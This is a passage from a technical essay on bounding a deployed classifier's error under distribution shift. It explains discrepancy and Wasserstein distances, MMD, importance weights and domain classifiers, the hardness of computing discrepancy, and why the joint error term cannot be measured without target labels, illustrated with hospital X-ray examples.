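Several alternatives don't use a hypothesis class. They assume covariate shift, under which a model's expected loss ℓ(x) at an input x is the same in both settings. The source and target losses are then averages of the same function ℓ over different inputs. If we know that ℓ belongs to some family of functions, the target loss can exceed the source loss by at most the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function in that family. This largest difference is the distance, so different families give different distances. Importance weights instead correct the source average directly.

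In the table, m is the number of inputs in each sample, and D is the number of dimensions of the input.

| Measure | Definition | How the margin shrinks | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy distance | Largest change in how often two classifiers disagree | √(d·ln(m)/m) | Finite VC dimension d |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Largest difference in average for functions of norm at most 1 in a kernel space | 1/√m | ℓ lies in the kernel space, with a known limit on its norm |
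| Wasserstein distance | Smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other | About m^(−1/D) when D is above 2 | ℓ changes gradually as the input changes |
| Importance weights | Target density divided by source density at each input | W/√m if the weights are known | Overlap, and a finite largest weight W |

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** uses a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs. A common kernel gives 1 for identical inputs and values closer to 0 for inputs further apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity of two source inputs, plus the average similarity of two target inputs, minus twice the average similarity of a source input and a target input. Calculating these averages from the samples requires no search. With this kernel, 5,500 inputs from each distribution give a margin of less than 0.1, however many dimensions the inputs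 have.

The difficulty is turning an MMD into a limit on loss. The kernel also defines a space of functions, where functions that vary sharply have large norms. If ℓ belongs to this space and has a norm of at most B, the target loss is at most the source loss plus B times the MMD. An MMD of 0.05 is helpful if B is 1 but useless if B is 20. Since ℓ depends on the label probabilities as well as the model, we can't determine B from unlabelled inputs alone. With the common kernel above, every function in the space is continuous, but a classifier's 0-1 loss usually jumps at its decision boundary, so the bound generally needs a smoother loss.

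**The Wasserstein distance** accounts for how far apart inputs are. In the earlier example with 1,000 slivers, the total variation distance is 0.5, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0005 because each input has to move only slightly. If ℓ changes by at most K for each unit of distance, the target loss is at most the source loss plus K times the Wasserstein distance. The 0-1 loss of the model with a cut-off of 0.75 has no such K, because it jumps from 0 to 1.

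Linear programming can estimate the Wasserstein distance from samples, and the estimate converges to the true distance if the inputs lie in a bounded region. But *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review of such measures, notes that the speed of convergence depends on the dimension. If the error shrinks as m^(−1/D) for m samples in D dimensions, halving it takes 2^D times as much data, or about a million times as much in 20 dimensions. The relevant dimension for X-rays is probably far below the number of pixels, but an auditor would have to justify any particular figure.

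Using MMD or the Wasserstein distance doesn't remove the need for target labels. In a table of published bounds, Redko and colleagues mark every bound based on either distance as containing a term that can't be estimated.

**Importance weights** correct the source error by weighting each source example by how much more common its input is in the target than in the source. The earlier reweighting of the cut-off example did this, using a weight of 2 for inputs above 0.5 and 0 for those below. Under covariate shift and overlap, the weighted source error equals the target error for any model, and calculating it doesn't require a hypothesis class.

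However, the estimate can rest on very few examples. If the largest weight is W, the Hoeffding margin is W times the usual one. With 10,000 labelled source examples, the margin is 0.024 when W is 2. Between NIH and Mount Sinai, some weights must be 1,800 or more, which makes the margin at least 22. Inequalities that use the variance of the weights can give a smaller margin. Even so, the hospital classifier would assign at most about five of 10,000 NIH images to Mount Sinai, and those images would largely determine the estimate of the error there.

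The weights are also unknown in practice. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, point out that analyses based on density ratios often assume the true ratio is known and so leave out the error in estimating it. Without further assumptions, that error can be as bad as the error in estimating total variation. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly over an enormous number of slivers, and the target inputs are spread evenly over a randomly chosen half of them. The true weight is 2 on the chosen half and 0 on the rest. But if there are so many slivers that no two draws land in the same one, the samples look just like samples from identical distributions, for which every weight would be 1.

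An auditor who knew W could set an upper limit on the target error without knowing the individual weights. Under covariate shift, the target error is at most W times the source error, which is why it could at most double in the cut-off example. But the auditor can't get an upper limit on W from samples either, because they may miss a small region where the weight is very large.

### What deployment adds

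All the margins above assume that the inputs are independent draws from two fixed distributions. Deployment data are often neither independent nor drawn from fixed distributions.

Inputs may come in related groups, such as five X-rays of each patient during a hospital stay. If those five were nearly identical, 5,500 images would provide about as much information as 1,100 independent ones, and a margin that shrinks as 1/√m would be more than twice as large as the formula suggests. An auditor can allow for this by counting patients instead of images, if the records identify them. Links between patients, such as a flu outbreak or a badly adjusted scanner, are harder to count.

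The target distribution can also change during sampling. A sample collected over a year describes the average of that year, but the hospital wants to know about its current patients. Collecting data for longer reduces the sampling error but makes the sample more out of date.

Suppose a hospital takes 100 images a day, already has a very large source sample, and sees a discrepancy of at most 0.001 between one day and the next. For a single pair of classifiers chosen in advance, it is best to use about the last 26 days of images. The sampling margin is then 0.027 and the allowance for drift is 0.013, for a total of 0.04. Using a whole year would reduce the sampling margin to 0.007 but raise the allowance for drift to 0.18.

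For the linear classifiers with 1,600 features, no collection period works. Even with the halved margin, the total never falls below 1.7, and collecting 23 million images at this rate would take more than 600 years. A web service with a million users a day could collect that many in under a month. Both cases also assume a limit on daily drift, and checking that limit would require estimating the distance between days.

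Repeated checks make errors more likely. If a hospital calculates a new 95% limit every week, two or three of the limits in a year could be wrong on average. If it plans for all 52 checks in advance, it can make the limits hold together with 95% confidence by increasing the margin for a single pair of classifiers by only about 44%. A system that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of checks, and Kifer and colleagues note that a test with limited memory will eventually raise a false alarm. They therefore control the chance of a false alarm within a given number of inputs. In one simulation, they ran a test on streams of 2 million numbers with no change. The test raised an average of 8 false alarms per stream when they set the chance of a false alarm at 5% per 20,000 numbers, and 0.6 when they set it at 5% per 50,000. These tests handled one number at a time, and they leave algorithms for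 higher dimensions as an open problem.

The margin can hide errors on rare groups of patients. If a new group makes up 1% of deployment inputs and the model is wrong on every input from that group, the target error rises by at most 0.01, which is well within a margin of 0.1. Getting a margin of 0.1 within a group that makes up 1% of patients at both hospitals takes about 370 group members from each hospital, which means sampling about 37,000 patients from each, even for a single pair of classifiers.

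Kifer and colleagues reduce the data needed to notice that a rare group has appeared. They divide the change in a region's share of inputs by roughly the square root of that share, so that changes in small regions count for more. If a range of values goes from containing no inputs to containing 1% of them, their theorem requires about 4,600 inputs per sample for 99% confidence that the change is real (their own rule of thumb gives 3,000). Without the adjustment, the requirement is about 1.4 million. The checker would still need labels to find out whether the model is wrong about the new group.

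## Can the distance be computed from the samples?

With enough data, the discrepancy between two samples is close to the discrepancy between the distributions they came from. The sample discrepancy is the largest change in disagreement rate, from one sample to the other, over all pairs of classifiers in the hypothesis class. Measuring how often one pair disagrees is easy, but for most useful classes, no known method of finding the pair with the largest change is both fast and guaranteed to succeed.

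### Training a domain classifier

Lemma 2 of Ben-David and colleagues turns the simpler H-divergence, which involves one classifier at a time, into an ordinary training problem. The checker labels every source input 0 and every target input 1, then looks for the classifier in the class that is best at telling them apart. For two samples of the same size, the H-divergence between the samples is

2 × ( 1 − the smallest value, over h in H, of [ share of source inputs that h labels 1 + share of target inputs that h labels 0 ] )

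The H-divergence can be computed from the error rates of the best domain classifier. Suppose this classifier is wrong on 5% of source inputs and 5% of target inputs. It then labels 95% of target inputs and 5% of source inputs as target, a difference of 0.90, which equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The H-divergence is twice the largest such difference, so it is 2 × 0.90 = 1.8. Half of that, 0.9, is the figure to compare with the discrepancy distance.

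The lemma requires that the class also contain the opposite of each of its classifiers, so that a domain classifier can call either side of a boundary "target". (With these labels, the published formula adds up the shares that h gets right rather than wrong. The answer is the same, because the opposite of the best classifier is the worst one.)

The distance is small only when even the best domain classifier does barely better than guessing. If the best one is wrong on 25% of inputs from each domain, half the H-divergence is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 only when the best one is wrong on 45% of inputs from each.

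The error rate must also be measured separately on source and target inputs. With 5,500 source inputs and 500 target inputs, a classifier that always answers "source" is wrong only 8% of the time overall. Using that 8% as the error rate for both would give an H-divergence of about 1.7. The actual error rates are 0 on source inputs and 1 on target inputs, which add up to 1 and give an H-divergence of 0.

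Computing the discrepancy distance requires a more complicated domain classifier, built from two members of the class, that labels a point "target" wherever the two disagree. Ben-David and colleagues note that when the class consists of linear classifiers, a network with two hidden units can represent any such domain classifier. In their experiment on product reviews, they instead trained a single linear classifier because that required no new methods.

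### The estimate errs in the wrong direction

The formula gives the correct distance only if the checker finds the best domain classifier in the class. Any other domain classifier has a larger sum of error rates and so gives a smaller distance. Suppose the best classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs from each side, but training stops at one that is wrong on 20%. Half the H-divergence is then estimated as 0.6 instead of 0.9. If training fails completely, the estimate is zero, as it would be for identical samples.

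Using a single classifier instead of a pair can also make the distance too small, even when training is perfect. If a class includes a classifier that gives every input the same label, as the class of linear classifiers does, its H-divergence is at most its HΔH-divergence and can be much smaller. In the earlier example, with cut-offs on a single number and target inputs between 0.25 and 0.75, half the H-divergence was 0.25, while the discrepancy was 0.5.

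The gap can be far wider with two measurements. Suppose each can be positive or negative, and the two always have the same sign at the target hospital and opposite signs at the source hospital. One classifier reports whether the first measurement is positive, and another reports whether the second is. They agree on every target input and disagree on every source input, so the discrepancy is 1.

A single straight line may still barely separate the two hospitals' patients. If each hospital's patients are spread evenly over the directions that its signs allow, any line through zero splits each hospital's patients in half. A line that misses zero splits the patients much farther from zero than the line almost evenly, and leaves all the patients much closer to zero on one side. The hospitals can therefore differ noticeably only among patients about as far from zero as the line is. If distances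 from zero are spread evenly over six powers of ten, the share of patients on one side of any line differs between the hospitals by at most about 0.05. The best linear domain classifier would then give a distance estimate of about 0.05 or less when the discrepancy is 1.

Both shortcuts produce a lower limit on the distance between the samples, but the bound needs an upper limit. Ben-David and colleagues say that their own estimate is a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is itself a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence. They add that the upper bound their theorem requires is computationally intractable for linear classifiers.

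So a domain classifier can show that two distributions differ, but not that they are similar. Suppose one misclassifies 5% of 1,000 fresh images from each hospital. By Hoeffding's inequality, half the H-divergence of any class containing that classifier is at least 0.845, with 95% confidence. An auditor can check this by running the classifier on more images. But if the developer reports that its domain classifier did no better than chance, the auditor has no upper limit on the divergence, since the developer may have used too small a network or stopped training too early.

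The developer also has an incentive to train a poor domain classifier, because a worse one makes the model look safer. The auditor can train another, and a better one would refute the developer's figure. If the auditor's classifier also fails to separate the domains, a hospital might reasonably worry a little less, but the theorem requires a limit that holds for every classifier in the class, including those nobody has tried.

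### When exact calculation is possible

For some simple classes, the search can be completed. With cut-offs on a single number, the checker goes through the sorted inputs from lowest to highest, tracking the share of source inputs passed minus the share of target inputs passed. The discrepancy is the highest value of this running difference minus the lowest. When source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and target inputs are uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, the running difference rises to 0.25, falls to −0.25 and returns to 0, so the discrepancy is 0.5.

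Mansour and colleagues show in *Domain Adaptation* that sorting is also enough to find the best weights for the source data. Each source point gets a weight equal to the share of target points between it and the next source point. The remaining discrepancy is the largest share of target points in any of these gaps.

They tested the method on an example where the correct label was positive only between −1 and 1, so no single cut-off could be right everywhere. The source inputs were centred on −1 and the target inputs on 1, both with a standard deviation of 2. Training on the unweighted source data put the cut-off at −1, which was wrong on about half of the target inputs. Training on the weighted data put it at 1, where it would be wrong on about 16%.

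In more dimensions, the checker can list every way that pairs of linear classifiers can divide the sample, and compare the source and target shares for each. Mansour and colleagues give a running time that grows as the number of points to the power 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of points therefore multiplies the work by 16 in two dimensions and by about a million in ten. This makes the method too slow for the product reviews, which have 1,600 word counts, and for X-ray images, which have even more pixels.

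Squared error is much easier. Suppose the class consists of linear predictors whose weight vectors have length at most 1. The difference between two such predictors is also linear, with a weight vector u of length at most 2, so its average square on any sample is a quadratic function of u. The discrepancy is the largest change in that average between source and target:

disc(S, T) = 4 × the largest absolute eigenvalue of ( E_S[xxᵀ] − E_T[xxᵀ] )

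Here xxᵀ is the table of products of every pair of measurements for one patient, and E_S and E_T are averages over the two samples. Suppose the average square of one measurement rises from 1 at the source hospital to 1.5 at the target and nothing else changes. The largest eigenvalue in absolute value is then 0.5, and the discrepancy is 2. A predictor that returns the measurement and one that returns its negative produce this discrepancy, because their squared difference is four times the square of the measurement.

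Standard software can compute the eigenvalues exactly even with 1,600 features. Semidefinite programming can find, in polynomial time, the source weights that minimise this discrepancy. In this case the checker gets the maximum itself rather than a lower limit, although the margin for finite samples still applies. But few deployed diagnostic models are linear predictors with a squared loss, and Mansour and colleagues' guarantee for squared loss does not bound the error on target data.

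### Why classification is hard

When a classifier gives yes-or-no answers, moving its boundary slightly either changes no labels or abruptly changes some, so the number of mistakes gives little indication of which way to move it. Ben-David and colleagues describe minimising this number as intractable for most reasonable classes of classifiers, and cite a 2003 proof that it is hard in general for linear classifiers.

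In practice, people minimise a smoother penalty that is at least as large as the number of mistakes. If the penalty is convex, standard methods can find its minimum for linear classifiers, but the classifier with the smallest penalty need not make the fewest mistakes. The smallest penalty is an upper limit on the smallest number of mistakes, so it gives another lower limit on the distance. An upper limit on the distance would require a lower limit on the number of mistakes that holds for every domain classifier in the class.

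The difficulty of the domain-classifier problem doesn't by itself prove that the discrepancy is hard to compute, because the discrepancy is defined over pairs of classifiers. Mansour and colleagues remarked in 2009 that computing it for 0-1 loss is closely related to agnostic learning, which means learning without assuming that some classifier in the class fits the labels perfectly. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024), Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues gave what they describe as the first hardness result for computing the discrepancy itself.

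Their Theorem 7.5 concerns two finite sets of points, with every point in a set equally likely. For any fixed ε above 0, it is NP-hard to tell pairs of sets whose discrepancy for linear classifiers is at least 1 − ε from pairs whose discrepancy is at most ε. The same is true for classifiers based on the sign of a polynomial of any fixed degree. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell the two kinds of pairs apart.

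The theorem therefore rules out crude approximations as well as exact answers. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm only has to distinguish a discrepancy of 0.99 or more from one of 0.01 or less, and any answer is acceptable when the discrepancy is in between.

The proof starts from a 2018 result by Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket. They proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of labelled points where a linear classifier gets nearly every label right from sets where no polynomial of a given fixed degree does much better than chance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat the positive points as one distribution and the negative points as the other.

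An algorithm that could tell a large discrepancy from a small one would also solve the 2018 problem. In the first case, some linear classifier gets nearly every label right. It disagrees with a classifier that always answers "negative" on nearly all of the positive points and almost none of the negative points, so the discrepancy is close to 1. In the second case, no quadratic classifier predicts the labels better than chance. If two linear classifiers disagreed noticeably more often on one set of points than on the other, whether they disagree on a point would predict its label better than chance. The product of their formulas is a quadratic whose sign shows whether they disagree, so that quadratic would beat chance, which contradicts the assumption. The discrepancy must therefore be close to 0.

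This is a worst-case result that applies only when the number of dimensions can grow. In any fixed number of dimensions, listing all the divisions takes polynomial time, though it quickly becomes impractical as the number rises. The theorem doesn't imply that images from two real hospitals form a hard case, and domain classifiers often find real differences easily. But when a classifier finds no difference, the person running it generally can't tell whether none exists or the classifier missed it.

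The theorem also limits how much an auditor can gain by leaving the search to the developer. A developer can give a short proof that the discrepancy is large by handing over the pair of classifiers. But unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists also doubt, some small discrepancies have no proof that an auditor could check in polynomial time. Even a developer with unlimited computing power couldn't supply one in those cases.

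Chandrasekaran and colleagues present the result as a reason to study narrower distances. They also found efficient tests for some restricted cases, which a later section covers.

### Large networks find too much

When the domain classifier is a large network, it often separates the domains so well that the bound becomes useless. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise hospital systems, and its error rates of 0.05% and 0.02% put half the H-divergence at 0.9993. If a class includes this network and a constant classifier, its discrepancy is at least about that large. The bound would then be vacuous even for a model with a source error of 0.01.

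The difference the network finds may have nothing to do with disease. Suppose the target hospital prints a small letter in the corner of every image, the source hospital does not, and the deployed model ignores the letter. A rich class probably contains a second model that gives the same answers on images without the letter and the opposite answers on images with it. The two models always agree at the source hospital and always disagree at the target hospital, so the discrepancy is 1, its maximum.

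More data would not reduce this distance, because it isn't an estimation error. If the deployed model is always right, the second model is right on every source image and wrong on every target image, so source labels cannot be used to tell the two models apart. A bound that covers every model in the class has to allow for the second one. An auditor who has the deployed model could erase the letter and confirm that the model's answers stay the same, but this would not change the discrepancy. Covering the corner of every image before measuring the distance would remove the letter, but a large network could probably still use contrast, image compression or scanner noise to distinguish source from target images.

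Rich classes can also produce a large estimate when the two distributions are identical. Lee, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Discrepancy Measure for Complex Models in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, used the same collection of handwritten digits as both source and target, so the true distance was 0. Their distances are half the H-divergence used here, so the maximum is 1. The average estimate over ten trials was 0.12 with linear models and 0.88 with a multi-layer neural network. On a second collection of handwritten characters, the estimates were 0.04 and 0.38.

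The network can only have learned chance differences between the samples, because both come from the same distribution. Testing the domain classifier on fresh images would reveal this, since no classifier could beat chance on average. But error on fresh images only measures how well that one classifier works, so it gives a lower limit on the distance for the whole class. The upper limit in the Ben-David bound adds a margin for the whole class to the distance computed from the smallest possible error on the original samples. With a large network, both the computed distance and the margin can be close to or above 1.

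Measuring the distance with a simpler class doesn't help either, because the bound applies only to models in the class that defines the distance. The 0.12 for linear models describes only how much a linear classifier's positive rate can change. A developer would have good reason to deploy the neural network instead, since it labelled 97.9% of the digits correctly in these tests, compared with 90.4% for the linear model.

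Limiting the search to pairs that include the best source classifier reduced the estimate for the network on the digits only from 0.88 to 0.84. Lee and colleagues therefore propose dropping the search. They train one classifier on the labelled source data and another on the same data plus the unlabelled target inputs, then measure how often the two disagree on target inputs. For the network on the digits, this gave 0.013.

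That number is quick to calculate, and it doesn't grow just because the class is rich. However, the error bound that uses it also includes a term for how often one of the two classifiers disagrees with the best possible classifier for the target. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the same classifier twice would make their distance 0 for any two distributions. The disagreement term would then have to account for the whole difference between the hospitals, and nobody can calculate that term without target labels.

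## Which part of the bound cannot be measured without deployment labels?

The joint error, λ, can't be measured without target labels because it includes the target error of the ideal joint classifier. With unlimited computing power, labeled source data and unlabeled target data, an auditor could find the source error and the discrepancy distance exactly, but not λ. Source labels provide a lower limit on λ, since it can't be less than the smallest source error of any classifier in the class. They provide no useful upper limit, because even the best source classifier might be wrong on every target input.

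Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge in their 2010 paper that they can't, in general, assume any relationship between the source and target labels, so they would have to estimate the target error of the ideal joint classifier without help from the source data. They add that anyone with enough target labels to do this accurately would have no need to adapt a source classifier. Their theory gives a rough idea of how many labels are enough. For linear classifiers with 1,600 features, when the discrepancy, its margin and λ add up to 0.715, it is best to ignore the source data once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples.

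An auditor with 1,000 labelled target examples wouldn't need λ, because they could estimate the deployed model's target error directly, with a Hoeffding margin of only about 0.04.

The bound in Theorem 8 of *Domain Adaptation* doesn't contain λ, but measuring two of its terms also requires target labels, because they depend on the best target classifier in the class.

### The same data with different labels

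In the original cut-off example, with source inputs between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 0.5 and 1, the correct cut-off was 0.70 and the model's was 0.75. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every target label is reversed, so that target inputs from 0.5 to 0.70 are positive and the rest are negative. The model is now wrong wherever it used to be right, and its target error rises from 0.10 to 0.90.

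The best joint classifier now has a cut-off of 1 and labels everything negative. It is wrong on 30% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs, so λ is 0.70. The table also includes a milder change, in which the target labels follow a looser definition of positive, as Mount Sinai's did for pneumonia.

| | Same rule (cut-off 0.70) | Looser target rule (cut-off 0.60) | Reversed target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
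| Source error | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Discrepancy distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total of the measurable terms | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| λ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Full bound | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| True target error | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The theorem holds in all three columns, but someone without target labels sees only the first three rows, which are the same in each column. If they leave out λ and report a bound of 0.55, they will be badly wrong when the labels are reversed. Theorem 8 also gives 1.25 in that case, of which 0.70 comes from the two terms that require target labels.

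No test can tell these three cases apart using labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, because all three produce such data with exactly the same probabilities. Any test therefore raises an alarm equally often in each case. If it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the labelling rule is the same, it detects the reversal at most 5% of the time, however much data it uses. Covariate shift holds in the first case and fails at every target input in the last, so nobody can verify covariate shift from such data.

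Without an assumption about target labels, no method can guarantee an informative upper limit on target error. If the correct label for every target input were the opposite of the model's answer, the target error would be 1, but the available data would look the same. A method whose 95% upper limits are valid in every case must therefore give a limit of 1 at least 95% of the time, even when the true error is 0.10.

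Covariate shift can be hard to refute even with target labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples. No two X-rays are identical, so any set of labels from two hospitals is consistent with a single labeling rule for both. To refute covariate shift, an auditor has to assume that similar images have similar chances of showing disease.

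### Which assumptions are enough?

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues study three assumptions: a small discrepancy, a small λ, and covariate shift. They call a set of assumptions sufficient if some learning method, given large enough samples, nearly always returns a classifier whose target error is close to the lowest in the class. The same method and sample sizes must work for every pair of distributions that meets the assumptions.

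By the Ben-David bound, if the discrepancy and λ are both small, target error can't be much higher than source error. This guarantee doesn't require covariate shift, and assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that covariate shift and a small discrepancy are not sufficient by interleaving the source and target inputs. For example, suppose each patient has a whole-number score from 1 to 2,000. Source patients have odd scores, target patients have even scores, and each score is equally likely within its group. All source patients are healthy. The hypothesis class is again the set of cut-offs, so two classifiers disagree on a run of consecutive scores. The numbers of odd and even scores in any run differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is only 0.001.

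The target patients could all be healthy or all be ill. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no score occurs in both the source and target groups, so no score changes its label. The data are the same in both cases, whatever the sample sizes. But any answer about a target patient that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so a classifier's target errors in the two cases add up to exactly 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Therefore, for any learning method, in at least one of the two cases, the target error will be 0.5 or more at least half the time.

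λ differs between the two cases, even though the class contains a perfect target classifier for each. A cut-off of 1 labels everyone ill, and a cut-off above 2,000 labels everyone healthy. λ is 0 if the target patients are healthy. If they are ill, it is 0.999, because a cut-off low enough to label them ill also mislabels the healthy source patients with scores in between.

A simplified version of their other proof shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough. Suppose source scores run from 1 to 1,000 and all source patients are healthy, while target scores run from 1,001 to 2,000. If the target patients are all ill, a cut-off of 1,001 classifies everyone correctly, and if they are all healthy, a cut-off above 2,000 does. In both cases λ is 0, but the discrepancy is 1, and the learner has no data that distinguish the two cases.

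Neither example has overlap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) cites a 2012 result by Ben-David and Urner that consistent estimation is possible under covariate shift with sufficient overlap, which means a learner would eventually succeed. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the missing inputs could have a very small probability in the source. If one source patient in a million had an even score, a sample of 10,000 source patients would include one only about 1% of the time.

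They also show that reweighting the source data can do great harm. Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and are positive except between 0.1 and 0.3, while all target inputs lie between 0 and 0.1. The best cut-off for the source is 0.3, which is wrong only on inputs below 0.1. If target labels follow the source rule, this classifier is wrong on every target input. Reweighting fixes this by ignoring source inputs above 0.1, which moves the cut-off to 0 and classifies every target input correctly.

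If the target labels are reversed, the original classifier has a target error of 0 and the reweighted one has an error of 1. The discrepancy is the same as when the target labels follow the source rule, and λ is fairly small in both cases (0.1 with reversed labels and 0.2 with the source rule). Someone with only unlabelled target inputs therefore cannot tell whether reweighting will help.

### Making the two domains look alike

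Many training methods are designed to reduce the measurable part of the bound. In domain-adversarial training, one network turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network is trained on source labels to predict labels from the representations. A third, the domain classifier, is trained to tell whether a representation came from source or deployment data, and the first network is trained to make it fail. If training succeeds, the source error is low and the source and deployment representations look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the Ben-David bound as the foundation of many such methods.

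Johansson and colleagues prove that fixing a representation can only lower the discrepancy and raise λ, if it changes them at all. Fixing the representation leaves only the classifiers that work through it. With fewer classifiers to choose from, the largest change in disagreement between a pair (the discrepancy) can't go up, and the smallest joint error (λ) can't go down. The training procedure measures the discrepancy but not λ.

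Zhao and colleagues give an example where λ goes from 0 to 1. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and labeled positive above −0.5. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and labeled positive below 1.5. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0 for any class that contains this classifier.

The representation then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets are now uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But values above 0.5 are positive in the source and negative in the target, and values below 0.5 are the reverse. For each value, any classifier is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and a classifier with zero source error is wrong on every target input.

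For such a model, aligning the domains lowers the discrepancy for interval classifiers from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1, so the Ben-David bound stays at 1. The entire bound now comes from λ, which people can't measure without deployment labels, instead of from the discrepancy, which they can.

Johansson and colleagues illustrate the problem using the two measurements from the previous section, which have the same sign at the target hospital and opposite signs at the source hospital. Suppose patients are ill whenever the second measurement is positive, and the representation keeps only one measurement. Each measurement alone has the same distribution at both hospitals and can predict the source labels perfectly. A model that keeps the second has a target error of 0. A model that keeps the first learns that a negative value means illness, and it is wrong about every target patient. Covariate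 shift holds for the pair of measurements but not for the first alone, so an auditor who accepts the assumption for the raw inputs can't assume it also holds for a representation.

Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces λ with the average gap between the source and target labelling rules, as in Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues. (Their published theorem omits a necessary condition, that the labelling rules belong to the hypothesis class. Without it, a class with a single classifier would have a distance of 0, and under covariate shift the theorem would wrongly imply that the target error never exceeds the source error.)

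Measuring the gap between labelling rules also requires target labels, and even those may not determine it when the source and target inputs don't overlap. In the example, Zhao and colleagues define the target rule as positive for every input below 1.5, including source inputs, which makes the gap 0.5. If both domains instead label inputs as positive only between −0.5 and 1.5, every observable label stays the same, but the gap is 0. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that this kind of gap is ill-defined when the two distributions cover different inputs, and proposes a replacement that can be estimated from samples. But any measure that distinguishes the same-rule and reversed-label cases in the cut-off example would need those samples to include target labels.

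### When one class is more common in deployment

Alignment necessarily causes errors when class proportions differ between domains. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images that Zech and colleagues collected. If a representation made the two sets of images indistinguishable, any classifier using it would flag the same share of images at both hospitals. If it flagged 10%, its error would be at least 0.088 at NIH, where it flagged too many images, and at least 0.242 at Mount Sinai, where it flagged too few. The two errors would add up to at least 0.33 whatever share it flagged.

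Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ × ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations) )²

Here d_JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the source and target distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. The theorem applies when this distance is at least as large for the labels as for the representations.

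By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true source labels and the true target labels is at most the sum of three distances: from the true to the predicted source labels, from the predicted source labels to the predicted target labels, and from the predicted to the true target labels. The first is at most √ε_S(h) and the last is at most √ε_T(h). The middle one is at most the distance between the representations, because the predictions depend only on the representations. Rearranging and squaring gives the result.

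For the pneumonia figures, the distance between the label distributions is about 0.40, so perfect alignment implies a joint error of at least 0.08, a weaker bound than the 0.33 from comparing the shares directly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always tight. In their own example, half of the inputs are positive in each domain, so the lower bound is 0 although the joint error is 1. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), a follow-up paper, concludes that methods that align representations and minimise source error are fundamentally flawed when the label proportions differ.

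Alignment often helps in practice, though. Johansson and colleagues cite results for models trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits laid over photographs. Accuracy was above 55% with source data alone, above 80% when training also used unlabelled target images, and above 95% with target labels.

Without target labels, it is hard to know when alignment has stopped helping. Zhao and colleagues ran domain-adversarial training on four pairs of digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits their theory, although other effects of long training might also contribute. A developer with only source labels would have seen the rising source accuracy but not the fall in target accuracy.

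Johansson and colleagues used the plain digits as the source and removed more and more of the ten digits from the target. The source still covered every kind of image left in the target, so ordinary training on the source should have worked well. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more digits. They then kept the learned representation and retrained only the final classifier, using target labels. The retrained classifier did almost as well as a model trained entirely on labelled target data, so the representation had kept most of the information about the labels.

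Low target error after retraining with target labels doesn't show that λ was small, because λ is the lowest combined source and target error that a single classifier can achieve. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, a classifier retrained with target labels would make no mistakes on the target, yet λ is 1.

Johansson and colleagues also derive a bound that measures how well the source covers the target, instead of requiring the two distributions to match. The bound still includes a term they call "unobservable", which accounts for information that the representation discards and that matters more in the target than in the source. This term is zero if the representation discards nothing, but such a representation can't create overlap that the inputs lacked.

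### How often does the relation between inputs and labels change?

A formula in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) separates the effects of new inputs and new labels. Let Z_S(x) be the model's average loss on source examples with input x, and let Z_T(x) be the same average for the target. The change in average loss from source to target is then

( E_T[Z_S] − E_S[Z_S] ) + E_T[Z_T − Z_S]

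The part in the first brackets comes from new inputs, and the rest comes from changed labels. In the cut-off example, new inputs always raise the error by 0.05. The looser target rule adds another 0.20, and reversing the labels adds 0.80. Calculating Z_T requires target labels, so evidence on how often labels change comes only from settings where someone has collected those labels.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says that changes in inputs are more common in computer vision, because people label different images consistently. In tables of data, the relation between inputs and labels often changes, because the tables omit variables that affect the label. For example, people with the same age, job and education may earn different amounts in two places because the local economies differ in ways the table doesn't record. The paper tests its methods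 on 7,650 pairs of places from three datasets, one of which concerns income.

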